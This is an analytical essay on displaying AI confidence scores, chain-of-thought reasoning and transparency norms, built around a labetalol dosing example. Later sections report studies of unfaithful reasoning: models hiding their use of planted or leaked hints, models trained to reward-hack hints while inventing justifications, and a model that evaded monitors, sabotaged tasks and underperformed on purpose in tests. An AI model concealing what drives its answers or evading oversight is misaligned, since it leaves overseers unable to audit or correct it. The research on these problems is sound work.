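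The commercial pressure to hide doubt is real, but it doesn't show that users are better off without the information. It probably helps explain why few companies show doubt in their products, and it makes them likely to resist a display. It is perhaps also a reason for a common rule, so that the first company to admit doubt doesn't lose customers.

### What a score reveals and what it costs

Detailed token probabilities can reveal proprietary information about a model, which gives developers a reason to withhold them. But a developer can calculate confidence on its own servers and show users only the result, which is all they need. If the result is one of two or three labels, it should reveal far less than a probability for every token. Other companies couldn't build their own displays without the raw probabilities, but outsiders could still test the labels by grading the answers that carry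 them. This objection applies mainly to the interfaces that developers offer programmers, and much less to a coarse label for users.

Computation is a serious problem only for repeated sampling, because generating ten answers to a question takes about ten times the computation of generating one. The other three signals add very little. Tao and colleagues point out that hedging words need neither token probabilities nor repeated sampling, although most models use them poorly without special prompts or training.

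Li, Wu and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence in about ten tokens before it answers. Getting a score this way takes more than 92% fewer tokens than with methods that answer first. Software could use the early score to decide whether to search the web or pass the question to a stronger model. But the score estimates how likely the model is to get the question right, so it would be the same whether the model went on to answer 100 mg or 200 mg.

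A deployer could use a score that takes little compute on every question and resample only the doubtful ones. If a fifth of questions get ten further answers, the average is three answers per question. This mostly answers the cost objection, provided the score can identify the questions worth resampling.

### Answers that can't be right or wrong

A confidence percentage is meaningful only when an answer can be right or wrong. We can check whether 60% of the drug doses marked "60%" were right, but no such check is possible for poems. Software can still produce a number for questions that have no correct answer. Asked whether the benefit of labetalol in early pregnancy is worth the risk, a model might reach the same verdict in 95 of 100 attempts. Displaying "95%" would present the model's consistency as correctness, on a judgement that belongs to the patient and her doctor.

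For open-ended work, even consistency may be undefined. He and colleagues note that many general tasks lack a suitable criterion for deciding which answers agree. Someone who asks for ten story ideas wants them to differ, so low agreement would be a good sign.

A percentage on such answers has no good defence. The company should limit the display to claims that somebody could check, and advice often contains a few. A reply about whether to change drugs, for example, may state how common a side effect is, and the display can score that statement even though it can't score the recommendation. But people may take a missing score as assurance. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on answers with no stated confidence nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that claimed certainty. The display should therefore mark the recommendation as a judgement that has no score.

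Another objection is that the word "confidence" suggests a mind with beliefs. A display can avoid this by reporting how many similar answers were right in tests, just as a weather forecast can give a 70% chance of rain without implying that the forecasting software believes anything. The problem is harder to avoid in the chatbot's own sentences, where a phrase like "I'm not sure" sounds like a report from a mind. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges improved people's answers more than impersonal ones did, so designers may have to choose between the more accurate wording and the more effective one.

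### Other ways to answer the labetalol question

A company whose model gives a doubtful drug dose could do several things besides show a percentage, but which one works depends on why the dose might be wrong. The model may answer 100 mg on one run and 200 mg on another. It may have learned a wrong dose that it repeats every time, and a display that is calibrated on average can still give that answer a high score. Or the right dose may depend on something the patient hasn't mentioned, such as their age.

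| Response | Model wavers between doses | Model has learned a wrong dose | Dose depends on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | Avoids the error, loses a dose that may be right | No help if the score is high | Avoids the error, but the patient doesn't learn what was missing |
| Hedge the dose only | Directs the patient to the claim to check | No help if the score is high | Prompts a check, but of the wrong thing |
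| Show sources | Lets the patient settle it | Lets the patient find the error | Helps if the source covers their case |
| Ask a clarifying question | Little help | No help | Supplies what was missing |
| Show confidence only when low | Prompts a check | Silence may reassure | Prompts a check, but of the wrong thing |

Withholding an answer protects the patient only if they then consult a reliable source. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, a cautious threshold also discarded about half the right answers. The results from Nahar and colleagues suggest that chatbots should rarely withhold answers and should give a reason when they do. Withholding is suitable when a mistake would be serious and the chatbot can point to a better source.

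Hedging only the dose leaves the advice about food and timing intact, but the hedge has to be in the right place. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges in a collaborative task. When researchers hedged exactly the AI messages that were wrong, people's acceptance of those messages fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct messages hardly changed. When they placed hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedges were on correct messages, and the hedges had no significant effect. Relying on the model's usual style of hedging would be worse. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and that hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. The company should use a score it has tested to decide when to hedge.

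Sources are the only option in the table that can expose a learned error, because they bring in information from outside the model. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which sources helped people reject wrong answers. But people have to open the sources, and participants in the 2026 experiment did so for fewer than half the replies. Replies also often contain no link to open. Biswas and Lin detected appeals to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of the replies they studied but a web address in only 1.33%, although the records may have lost some links. A genuine source can also mislead. A page stating that 200 mg twice daily controls many patients' blood pressure would seem to support the wrong starting dose, so the link should lead to the sentence about starting treatment.

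If a drug's dose depends on the patient, the chatbot should ask about the patient. If it doesn't ask, it could state its assumption, but models seldom do. In *Wrong with Confidence*, only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context, and 52% of the answers to such questions were wrong.

Questions can also make people less careful. Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a smart lock, and the AI asked half of them two questions before answering. Those people were more satisfied and spent an average of 55 seconds reading each reply, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They also accepted 52% of the faulty replies unchanged, compared with 39%. They were especially likely to accept a faulty reply when the fault was in a part the questions had touched on. A patient who has just given their age may assume that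 the chatbot has adjusted the dose for it. The chatbot should therefore state whether it has, and link to the line about older patients.

Showing confidence only when it is low keeps warnings rare and avoids the extra trust that a "high" label may create. With the same 100 answers, marking only the weaker half would flag 20 of the 25 errors. Someone who checks anything below 80% would make the same choices as if both figures were shown. Someone who needs 95% certainty might assume the unmarked answers are safe, though one in ten is wrong. The company should set a stricter threshold for drug doses than for recipes and tell users what an unmarked answer means.

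For this patient, a good reply would first ask about age, asthma and any recent injections of the drug. It would then give the dose with a link to the matching line of the product text, and express doubt about the dose if a tested confidence score was low. A percentage would add little because the patient can check the dose so quickly. It would be more useful for a question that takes an hour to check, because it could help the patient decide whether to check.

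## What displayed reasoning reveals

Instead of a confidence score, a chatbot could show the patient how it arrived at the labetalol dose. A reader of the model's chain of thought might see it go back and forth between two doses. How much this helps depends on which text the chatbot shows and how closely that text matches the process that produced the dose.

### Four things called reasoning

A product that offers to show its model's reasoning could be showing quite different things:

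| | What it is | What a patient could learn | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computation | The arithmetic on activations that produces each token | Nothing directly, though a probe can turn part of it into a score | Whatever the probe doesn't measure |
| The raw chain of thought | The full intermediate text | Which doses came up, and any hedges | Influences the model never put into words |
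| A summary | A shorter version for display | The main steps | Hesitation and discarded options |
| A later explanation | New text that gives reasons for a finished answer | An argument and some facts to check | How the model reached the answer |

When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, ChatGPT showed users a summary of the chain of thought, according to OpenAI's *o1 system card*. Summaries may leave out hesitation. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) found no hedges in 35.4% of summarised chains, compared with only 17.7% of raw ones. Summarising may not explain the whole gap, because companies that release only summaries may also have different models. Answers were right 96.1% of the time when the chain contained no hedges, but a summary without hedges should reassure a reader less than a raw chain without them.

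Software can extract more information from a raw chain than a reader can. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) tracked three measures of uncertainty throughout the chain and found that, on mathematical and logical problems, the way they changed strongly predicted whether the answer was right. The probability of the answer is less informative by the end of the chain. *The Cost of Reasoning* found that in models for images and text, this probability rose along the chain at almost the same rate for right and wrong answers.

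Even a raw chain of thought is not a transcript of the model's computation. Researchers test how much the answer depends on the chain by altering it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models could still reach the right answer after researchers cut their chains short or corrupted them. It also cites work in which the text beyond about 70 to 85% of a chain's length had less and less influence on the answer.

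*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) ran a related test on four models deciding whether to refuse a request. The researchers sampled eight reasoning chains for each prompt, cut them off at different points and had the model reply from each cut. They classed the large majority of segments as "performative", meaning roughly that the text continued towards a decision without changing it. Deciding whether to refuse takes less reasoning than a long calculation, so the chain may matter more for other tasks.

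### Faithful reasoning and the planted hint

A chain of thought is faithful if it reports the considerations that produced the answer. (Faithful confidence, by contrast, concerns how sure the model sounds.) A model can faithfully report the reasoning that led it to a wrong dose, or give a sound argument for the right dose that isn't how it reached its answer.

Nobody can list every consideration behind an answer by inspecting the activations, so researchers plant one and look for it:

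1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They check whether the chain mentions the hint.

If the labetalol question came with a note that a Stanford professor favours 200 mg, and the model switched from 100 mg to 200 mg, the note probably caused the switch. A chain of thought that gave only pharmacological reasons for 200 mg would then be unfaithful.

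In 2025, Anthropic ran a test of this kind on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For one group of more troubling hints, such as a message saying the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

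Anthropic noted that the hints were contrived and that the questions were too easy for the models to need a written chain of thought. On harder tasks, a model may have to write down what it relies on.

Both models are now old. In March 2026, Young reported tests of 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run, using 498 questions and six types of hint. He analysed the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong option the hint pointed to, and looked for mentions of the hint separately in the chain of thought and in the answer the user would see.

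| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answer would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. The share of cases in which the chain mentioned the hint but the answer didn't ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of the 819 answers from gpt-oss-120b mentioned a hint, although 93.0% of its chains did. Models usually mentioned the hint in both the chain and the answer when it was a professor's opinion, but when it was leaked or unauthorised information, they mentioned it only in the chain in 62.7% of cases.

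These chains look far more open than the ones Anthropic tested, but the two studies measured different things. Young counted a mention whenever the text contained a keyword such as "professor", "source" or "pattern", which a chain of several thousand tokens can easily include by accident. He also counted every answer that matched the hinted wrong option as influenced by the hint, including any mistakes the model would have made without it. In a companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), the share of chains judged faithful was 69.7% or 82.6%, depending on the automatic classifier used.

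*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any chain is a selective account of a very large computation, so it can leave out one influence and report others accurately. The hint tests are good evidence that a chain can omit something decisive, but we can't use them to estimate what share of a chatbot's everyday reasoning is faithful.

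Such an omission matters less to the patient than to someone auditing the model. The patient can check an argument for 100 mg against the leaflet, wherever the argument came from. An auditor checking whether the model took a forbidden shortcut needs any such shortcut to appear in the chain.

### When doubt disappears before the answer

Suppose the chain for the labetalol question starts with 100 mg twice a day, includes a remark that 200 mg twice a day also sounds familiar, contains doubts about both doses, and ends with 100 mg. The patient sees only the sentence "Adults usually start on 100 mg twice a day."

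Stating the answer without hedging might be justified. If the chain had noted that 200 mg is an ordinary dose later in treatment, the reasoning would have resolved the doubt. But if the model just picks one dose and stops mentioning the other, the doubt is dropped without being resolved. Frequent disagreement between the model's answers on repeated attempts would suggest this.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of each step in a reasoning chain with the model's uncertainty at that step. One version of the method holds the earlier steps fixed, generates ten alternative continuations and measures the share that agree with the original step. As in the measure of Yona and colleagues, a step's faithfulness is one minus the gap between this share and the decisiveness of the step's wording.

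In the labetalol chain, the hesitant step might have a decisiveness of 0.5, and six of ten continuations might agree with it, for a score of 0.9. The next step gives the dose as 100 mg without hedging. Since the model has already chosen that dose, all ten continuations might agree, for a score of 1.0. The chain would then average 0.95, even though the patient sees only the last step and learns nothing of the doubt. A good score on this measure therefore doesn't show that the final answer expresses the model's doubt.

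Gani and colleagues tested seven models on five sets of questions and found that the wording of the models' reasoning chains tracked their internal confidence poorly. Training a model to reason did not by itself improve the match, and prompts that help ordinary models mostly failed. The results also depended on how the researchers estimated internal confidence, since different methods gave substantially different estimates for the same chains.

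Tone was also a poor guide to accuracy. One model, QwQ-32B, wrote steps with an average decisiveness of about 0.54 on a set of multi-step reasoning problems and almost the same on a set of expert questions, but it got 65% of the first set right and 11% of the second.

A confidence number stated after the reasoning may be more useful than the tone of the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions, and the reasoning models expressed better-calibrated confidence in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

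Xu (2026), in *Can You Trust What I Think?*, tracked individual claims from a model's chain of thought to its final answer. Small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek's models wrote biographies, and software labelled the factual sentences in their chains of thought as speculative, low-certainty or high-certainty. The models included uncertain claims in the finished biographies only slightly less often than confident ones. In models with at least 8 billion parameters, expressed certainty matched correctness to some degree, so it would have been useful to tell readers about the doubts. These results are preliminary, and the software didn't label certainty in the biographies, so the study can't show how many of the uncertain claims were still hedged there.

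Futurism's *Scheming AI* describes how OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview gave a confident answer although its chain of thought suggested that it was "uncertain about this answer". The Verge Today's *Openai o1 model research safety alignment* puts such overconfident responses at 0.02% of cases. That count can include only doubts that appear in the chain and that someone recognises.

Some doubt does reach the user. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. A hedge is therefore a useful warning, but answers without one are still often wrong. None of these studies measures how often doubt fails to reach the user when people ask the leading chatbots of late 2026 ordinary questions.

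### Signalling doubt during the reasoning or after it

Developers could train a model to show its uncertainty. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. One model outputs a confidence score after its answer, and another inserts a marker wherever its reasoning seems unreliable.

The first model scores $2p - p^2$ for a right answer with stated confidence $p$, and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. This is one point for being right, minus the Brier penalty, so a useless answer with zero confidence scores zero.

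On factual questions, training reduced the expected calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Giving every answer a confidence of 36% would produce a Brier score of about 0.23, so the trained model must have learned to give higher confidence to answers that were more likely to be correct. In a separate comparison, the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 50% fell from 88.5% to 3.2%.

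The second model earns 5 points for a right answer without a marker and 3.5 for a right answer with one. A wrong answer earns 0 with a marker and −2 without. If the chance of being right is $q$ and the marker doesn't change the answer, using it pays when

$$3.5q > 5q - 2(1-q), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q < \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 0.57$$

After training, 58.7% of wrong answers came with a marker, up from 38.0%. Accuracy across six sets of questions rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but much of this gain may come from finishing replies in the right format. The share of replies that ended with the answer line the grading software looked for rose from 58.9% to 99.9%.

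Guo and colleagues then used the signals to decide when software should search for evidence and have the model answer again. When the signal was the marker, a probe of the model's activations made the final decision. They tested this on 500 questions from each of five sets.

| When the software searched | Questions with a search | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 25.9% |
| Always | 100% | 28.4% |
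| After a low confidence score | 48.1% | 41.6% |
| After a marker in the chain | 61.4% | 40.9% |

Searching every time helped little overall, partly because it made the answers worse on two of the five sets. The confidence score worked slightly better with fewer searches, and it suits deciding whether to accept a whole answer. The marker, though, identifies the weak step before the model commits to an answer.

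For the labetalol question, software could look up the product text when the model is uncertain whether the dose is 100 mg or 200 mg. The patient would then get a dose backed by a source, which is more useful than a record of the uncertainty. The experiments covered only factual questions and involved no users, so they don't show how people would interpret a visible marker.

### What readers do with visible reasoning

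*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) proposes judging a display of reasoning by whether people can tell what each step contributes, find the step where an error began, and trust the answer as much as the evidence warrants. Existing experiments give little reason to expect that ordinary readers can locate errors or adjust their trust in this way.

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read flawed reasoning chains and reported whether they noticed an error, agreed with the model and trusted it. Higher trust and agreement were associated with fewer detected errors, so a reader's trust in a chain is poor evidence that the chain is sound. The association doesn't prove that trust makes people careless, since people who miss an error also have less reason for distrust.

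Participants often missed errors of omission, perhaps because readers supply a missing step themselves. This would be a serious problem with the labetalol answer, because a chain of reasoning that never mentioned asthma could contain no false statements, and a patient with asthma would see nothing to object to.

A clear layout can also discourage checking, as the step diagrams of Villavicencio and colleagues did. Those diagrams included uncertainty scores, so plain reasoning text might have a different effect.

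Reasoning text can mislead models too. Xu found that models could judge whether a fact was true when they saw it alone, but were more easily misled when they also saw the full chain of reasoning. A small program trained for the same task did best when given the fact and only the matching sentences from the chain. This suggests showing the patient the two or three lines about the dose instead of the whole chain, though none of these studies tested that on people.

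### Why companies hide the raw text

OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought largely to keep competitors from training models on it, according to The Verge Today. Training on another model's chains works. One of the models Gani and colleagues tested, Qwen3-8B, is a small open model that DeepSeek trained on chains from its much larger R1.

Raw chains of thought can also be hard to read, and showing users a summary instead avoids this problem. Young notes that an early DeepSeek model, trained purely by reinforcement learning, mixed languages in its chains.

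These reasons justify withholding thousands of words of raw text, but not removing the doubt from the summary. A patient could easily read one line saying that the model's reasoning went back and forth between 100 mg and 200 mg, and that line would give a competitor almost nothing to train on.

Secrecy also limits outside research. A hint test requires the raw chain, because a summary might omit the mention of the hint. Young could run his test on open-weight models, but outsiders can't repeat it on GPT-6 Astra while OpenAI gives programmers only encrypted chains.

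### One text for two audiences

Developers read a model's raw chains of thought, both directly and with software, for signs that it is cheating or exceeding its instructions. They call the ease of detecting this "monitorability". Showing users the same text could make it less useful for monitoring.

Showing users a model's chains of thought becomes dangerous if the company trains the model on their ratings, because this rewards chains that people like. Raters tend to dislike hedges, so the chains would probably come to sound more confident. The training could also remove signs of misconduct from the chains without stopping the misconduct. Both changes would leave auditors with less to learn from the chains.

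Automated graders, the models that score outputs during training, can create the same pressure. OpenAI therefore aims to keep chains of thought away from them, but it has disclosed that graders read the chains in some training of its recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the evidence that this had not damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

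Keeping graders away from the chain removes one pressure on it but doesn't make it faithful. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched planted hints. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings their chains mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time. The chains often contained invented arguments for the wrong answer. Training Claude to make better use of its chain on hard mathematics and coding problems raised the chain's faithfulness at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

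OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to escape detection, OpenAI's monitors sometimes missed sabotage and deliberate underperformance. The system card, as quoted by Gizmodo, calls the overall decline in monitorability "substantial".

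OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. It still describes monitorability as a core goal of its research and wants auditing methods that don't depend on the chain of thought. In the overview, OpenAI doesn't attribute the decline to graders or to showing reasoning to users, so Astra's results aren't evidence that either caused it.

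A model's design can also affect what its displayed reasoning reveals. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written words. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI has released test data and code that other developers could use to report comparable results.

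Writing a separate text for each audience could ease the conflict. The raw chain would stay out of user ratings and automated grading, and the user would get an account that the company could train and test for accuracy. *SelfReflect* proposes a suitable form for that account, a summary of all the answers the model considers possible and how likely each one is. For labetalol, it might read "Probably 100 mg twice a day, but possibly 200 mg twice a day." Researchers can check the summary by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often it gives each dose.

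This arrangement would let the company improve the text shown to users without directly rewarding a polished chain of thought. It leaves open who besides the developer should be able to read the raw chain. The separation may also be incomplete. If one model writes both the chain and the summary, training it to write better summaries could change its chains too. The company would need to measure how well the chains can be monitored again after each round of training.

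## What a transparency norm would have to require

A company could publish how often its chatbot gets drug doses right, show a patient how reliable a particular dose recommendation is, display the model's reasoning, or let outsiders check its records. People call all of these transparency. A rule that required only "transparency" would let the company pick the easiest one, which might not help the patient.

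### Four kinds of disclosure

Suppose four companies' chatbots each give a patient the same wrong starting dose for labetalol, 200 mg twice a day, and each company makes only one kind of disclosure.

| Kind of disclosure | What the company provides | What goes wrong anyway |
|---|---|---|
| System-level | A web page reports that the chatbot got 92 of 100 questions about doses right | The patient can't tell from the page whether this answer is a mistake |
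| Answer-level | The reply has "60%" beside it | Nobody outside the company knows whether answers with that mark are right 60% of the time |
| Reasoning | The patient can open a chain of thought that compares 100 mg with 200 mg and settles on 200 mg | The argument reads well, and no figure warns that the chatbot is often wrong about doses |
| Access for auditors | An outside team can examine the raw chains, the scores and the graded answers | The patient sees only the sentence with the dose |

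These disclosures also suit different readers. Bhatt and colleagues' imagined cancer tool has separate audiences, including doctors, patients and a board that reviews doctors' decisions across many hospitals. The board could discover from pooled records that the tool makes more errors with younger patients, which no patient could learn from a single score. An auditor could similarly discover that a chatbot makes more errors about rare drugs.

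### Four tests of whether disclosure informs anyone

The philosopher Onora O'Neill defines transparency as no more than putting content in the public domain. In *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), written with Bardrick, she accepts that publication gives institutions some incentive to meet expected standards. But people with little time or knowledge often can't find, understand or assess what an institution has published. She also rejects "more trust" as a goal, since more trust would hardly have helped the people Bernie Madoff defrauded. She wants people to place trust and mistrust well, which requires them to judge whether an institution is honest, competent and reliable.

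O'Neill sat on the working group for the Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), a report by Britain's national academy of science on sharing research data. The group held that merely disclosing data has very little value, and set four requirements:

- Accessible: people can readily find the data.
- Intelligible: people who want to understand or scrutinise the data can follow the account of them, so different audiences need different accounts.
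- Assessable: recipients can judge what kind of claim they are reading, how competent and reliable its source is, and what interests might have influenced it.
- Usable: others can reuse the data, often for a different purpose, because suitable background information comes with them.

The same data can meet these requirements for one audience and fail them for another. The Royal Society points out that clinical trial regulators have well-defined rules for the data companies must submit, but that deciding what to give a patient support group is much harder.

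| Test | A bare "85% confident" label | A published chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible | Yes, it is beside the answer | Yes, if the patient can open it from the reply |
| Intelligible | No, people read it in several conflicting ways | Rarely for a patient if it is thousands of words long, though a specialist may follow it |
| Assessable | No, the patient doesn't know who measured the 85%, on which questions, or whether anyone did | Partly, since the patient can check a stated fact against the leaflet, but not whether the text reports what produced the dose |
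| Usable | Hardly, because the patient can't compare it with their own threshold without knowing what it counts | Useful to auditors and rival developers, but of little help to a patient about to take a tablet |

The confidence label needs more background, and the chain of thought needs a shorter version for patients and a test of its faithfulness. Assessability also requires an outside check, because a company that sells a chatbot has an interest in a high confidence figure. Medical journals increasingly ask authors to declare their interests.

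### Claims by a system and claims about it

In *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* (2018), the statistician David Spiegelhalter applies O'Neill's tests to algorithms and argues that people should expect trustworthy claims both by a system and about it. When a chatbot answers "100 mg twice a day" and adds "85% confident", both are claims by the system. Readers have no good reason to believe the confidence label without a claim about the system, such as "Answers marked 85% were right 85 times in 100". Disclosure about individual answers therefore depends on disclosure about the system.

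Spiegelhalter's *Should We Trust Algorithms?* (2020) proposes four phases of evidence for claims about a system, modelled on drug development, to promote "intelligent transparency". Researchers would first measure the system's performance on test cases, then compare it with people and test it on users, then run controlled trials of its effects, and finally monitor it in routine use.

One of his examples shows why a system's accuracy alone can't predict its effect on users. Over 29 months, researchers randomly assigned 40 junior doctors in emergency care to work with or without a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. The program was right only 64% of the time, and less than half the time when it diagnosed appendicitis. It very rarely corrected a doctor's wrong first diagnosis. Yet among patients whose pain had no specific cause, admissions and surgery fell by more than 45%. According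 to Spiegelhalter, the forms and the computer had encouraged junior doctors to commit to a diagnosis. Because a system's effects can be unrelated to its accuracy, a calibrated display could have no benefit.

He also distinguishes explaining an algorithm in general from explaining its current claim, and the second explanation should cover how confident the conclusion is and whether the case is within the system's competence. An older program called GLADYS gave a clear explanation of this kind. For one patient with stomach pain, it started from −8 points because about 30% of patients had peptic ulcers, then listed symptoms and history worth 28 points in favour of an ulcer and 12 points against. It converted the total of 8 points to a probability of 68%.

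In GLADYS, the points were the computation that produced the 68%, so a doctor who doubted the patient's family history of ulcers could remove its 4 points and see the total fall to 4. A patient can't check a published chain of thought this way, even though it may look like a similar list, because removing a sentence doesn't show how much it mattered.

### How disclosure can defeat its purpose

The PHG Foundation (2023), a health-policy organisation, argues that transparency often leads to mass disclosure without regard for the audience, instead of real communication. O'Neill raised this worry about medicine in *Accountability, trust and informed consent in medical practice and research* (2004). It also applies to a company that publishes a 200-page technical report but doesn't show a patient how confident its model is about a dose.

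The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen extends O'Neill's argument in *Transparency is Surveillance*. Transparency requires people to submit their reasons to outsiders' judgement. Doctors, scientists and teachers often have a special understanding of their work, so outsiders may fail to recognise their good reasoning. A pharmacist who expects complaints about an unusual but suitable dose might choose one that is easier to defend. Training a model on readers' ratings of its reasoning could create similar pressure.

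This objection is strong against asking the public to judge a model's reasoning, but weaker against showing them a tested confidence figure, because a patient can act on "right 85 times in 100" without evaluating any reasoning. Experts can also assess evidence on the public's behalf. The Royal Society concedes that usually only an expert can judge whether a source is scientifically competent, and that everyone else, including scientists in other fields, has to rely on peer review. People could rely on independent audits of confidence scores in the same way.

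Walmsley suggests in *AI and the Value of Transparency* that being able to challenge an AI system's decisions may still secure goals such as fairness, even if people can't fully understand the system. The patient could challenge a dose through a link to the product text or a pharmacist. But people seldom challenge an answer they have no reason to doubt, so a right to challenge works better alongside a warning.

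### What proposals for AI ask for

Proposals for AI differ in how much reasoning they would show. Bhatt and colleagues treat uncertainty as a complement to explanation. They describe CLUE, a method that identifies the inputs responsible for a model's uncertainty so that people can compare them with their own reasons for doubt. For a question about labetalol, a comparable display might show that the answer depends on the patient's age.

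Pinhanez wants interfaces to show uncertainty and make users distrust the system, but to leave out explanations that increase trust. He accepts explanations for professionals and auditors. Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022) likewise suggest in *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence* that confidence and performance figures may help users more than explanations do.

The experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues gives Pinhanez some support on explanations, since diagrams of reasoning steps led people to open fewer sources. Instilling general distrust is harder to defend. Warnings about an overconfident AI made people reject more good advice as well as more bad advice, so they don't produce the well-placed trust that O'Neill wants. A norm should require realistic estimates of uncertainty, but it should not require companies to make users suspicious of everything.

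A more user-centred approach starts from what people understand. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, distinguish informing people from persuading them. A persuasive message succeeds if people do what it recommends. Researchers test whether a message informed people by asking whether they understood it, whether it helped them decide and how trustworthy they found it. A company that judges its confidence display by how many users accept the answers is therefore measuring persuasion.

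Their review also gives advice on wording. People tend to see "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%", and are more likely to choose a treatment described by its survival rate than by its death rate. Giving both sides reduces this effect, as in "85 of 100 answers were right and 15 were wrong". Words and numbers should always appear together. Readers understood the IPCC climate panel's terms more accurately when the numbers were beside them than when the numbers were in a separate table. A "high confidence" label with its definition on a help page would have the same problem as the separate table.

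### The rules developers write for their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company intends its models to behave. The October 2025 version gave incorrect medication dosages as an example of an error in carrying out a task, and listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of such errors.

Expressing uncertainty was only a guideline, though, in an earlier version of the Model Spec that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz outlined in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. "Do not lie" ranked higher, as a user-level rule. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* put guidelines at the bottom of the order of authority, below instructions from users and deployers (whom OpenAI calls developers), so a deployer could presumably have told the model to answer without hedges.

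OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Spec in August 2026. On 29 October it reorganised the Spec around five values, including "honesty and transparency", and retired most of its detailed style guidance, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Honesty is so broad a value that it could justify showing a patient a percentage, a hedge or a general warning, so naming it doesn't determine what the patient should see.

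Product decisions can also change how much doubt users see. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing", and attributed the changes to user feedback. Removing a caveat helps readers if the answer is right but takes away a warning if it is wrong. The announcement gave no figures for either case.

These rules mainly govern what the model writes and does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) explains that it covers both ChatGPT and the API. Deployers who use the API design their own screens, so a rule for the model can't ensure that the screen shows a tested score or a link to the leaflet. The model might write "I'm not certain of this dose" while separate software puts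 a "high confidence" badge beside it. A transparency norm should therefore also cover the interface and require it to agree with what the model writes.

A written rule doesn't show that the model follows it. Guo and Wolfe introduced tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the company's Model Spec. These tests provide some evidence of whether the models follow the rules, but OpenAI both wrote the rules and designed the tests.

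### The minimum content of a norm

A norm that met O'Neill's tests would have to require at least six things of any company that shows a confidence score:

1. The company names the event that the score refers to. For labetalol, this could be "the starting dose matches the current UK product text for this patient". The country matters because British and American texts differ for some patients.
2. It describes the test population, including where the questions came from and when it tested them. The test should include the incomplete questions that people really ask, and the company should report results for groups such as rare drugs separately.
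3. It publishes the measured error at each confidence level, with a margin of uncertainty, and the share of wrong answers that had no warning.
4. It tests again after each change to the model, or to the instructions and search tools around it. It should also test periodically, because the right answers can change while the model stays the same.
5. It tests whether users understand the display. It could ask them how many of 100 answers with this mark they would expect to be wrong, and whether anyone has checked this particular answer.
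6. Someone without a stake in the result repeats the measurements on questions that the developer hasn't seen.

The retesting requirement would be demanding. OpenAI updated the fast models in ChatGPT on 10 February, 3 March and 16 March 2026, and mentioned tone in all three announcements. Even if an update doesn't change accuracy, it can change which answers contain a hedge, and that changes what readers should infer from an answer without one.

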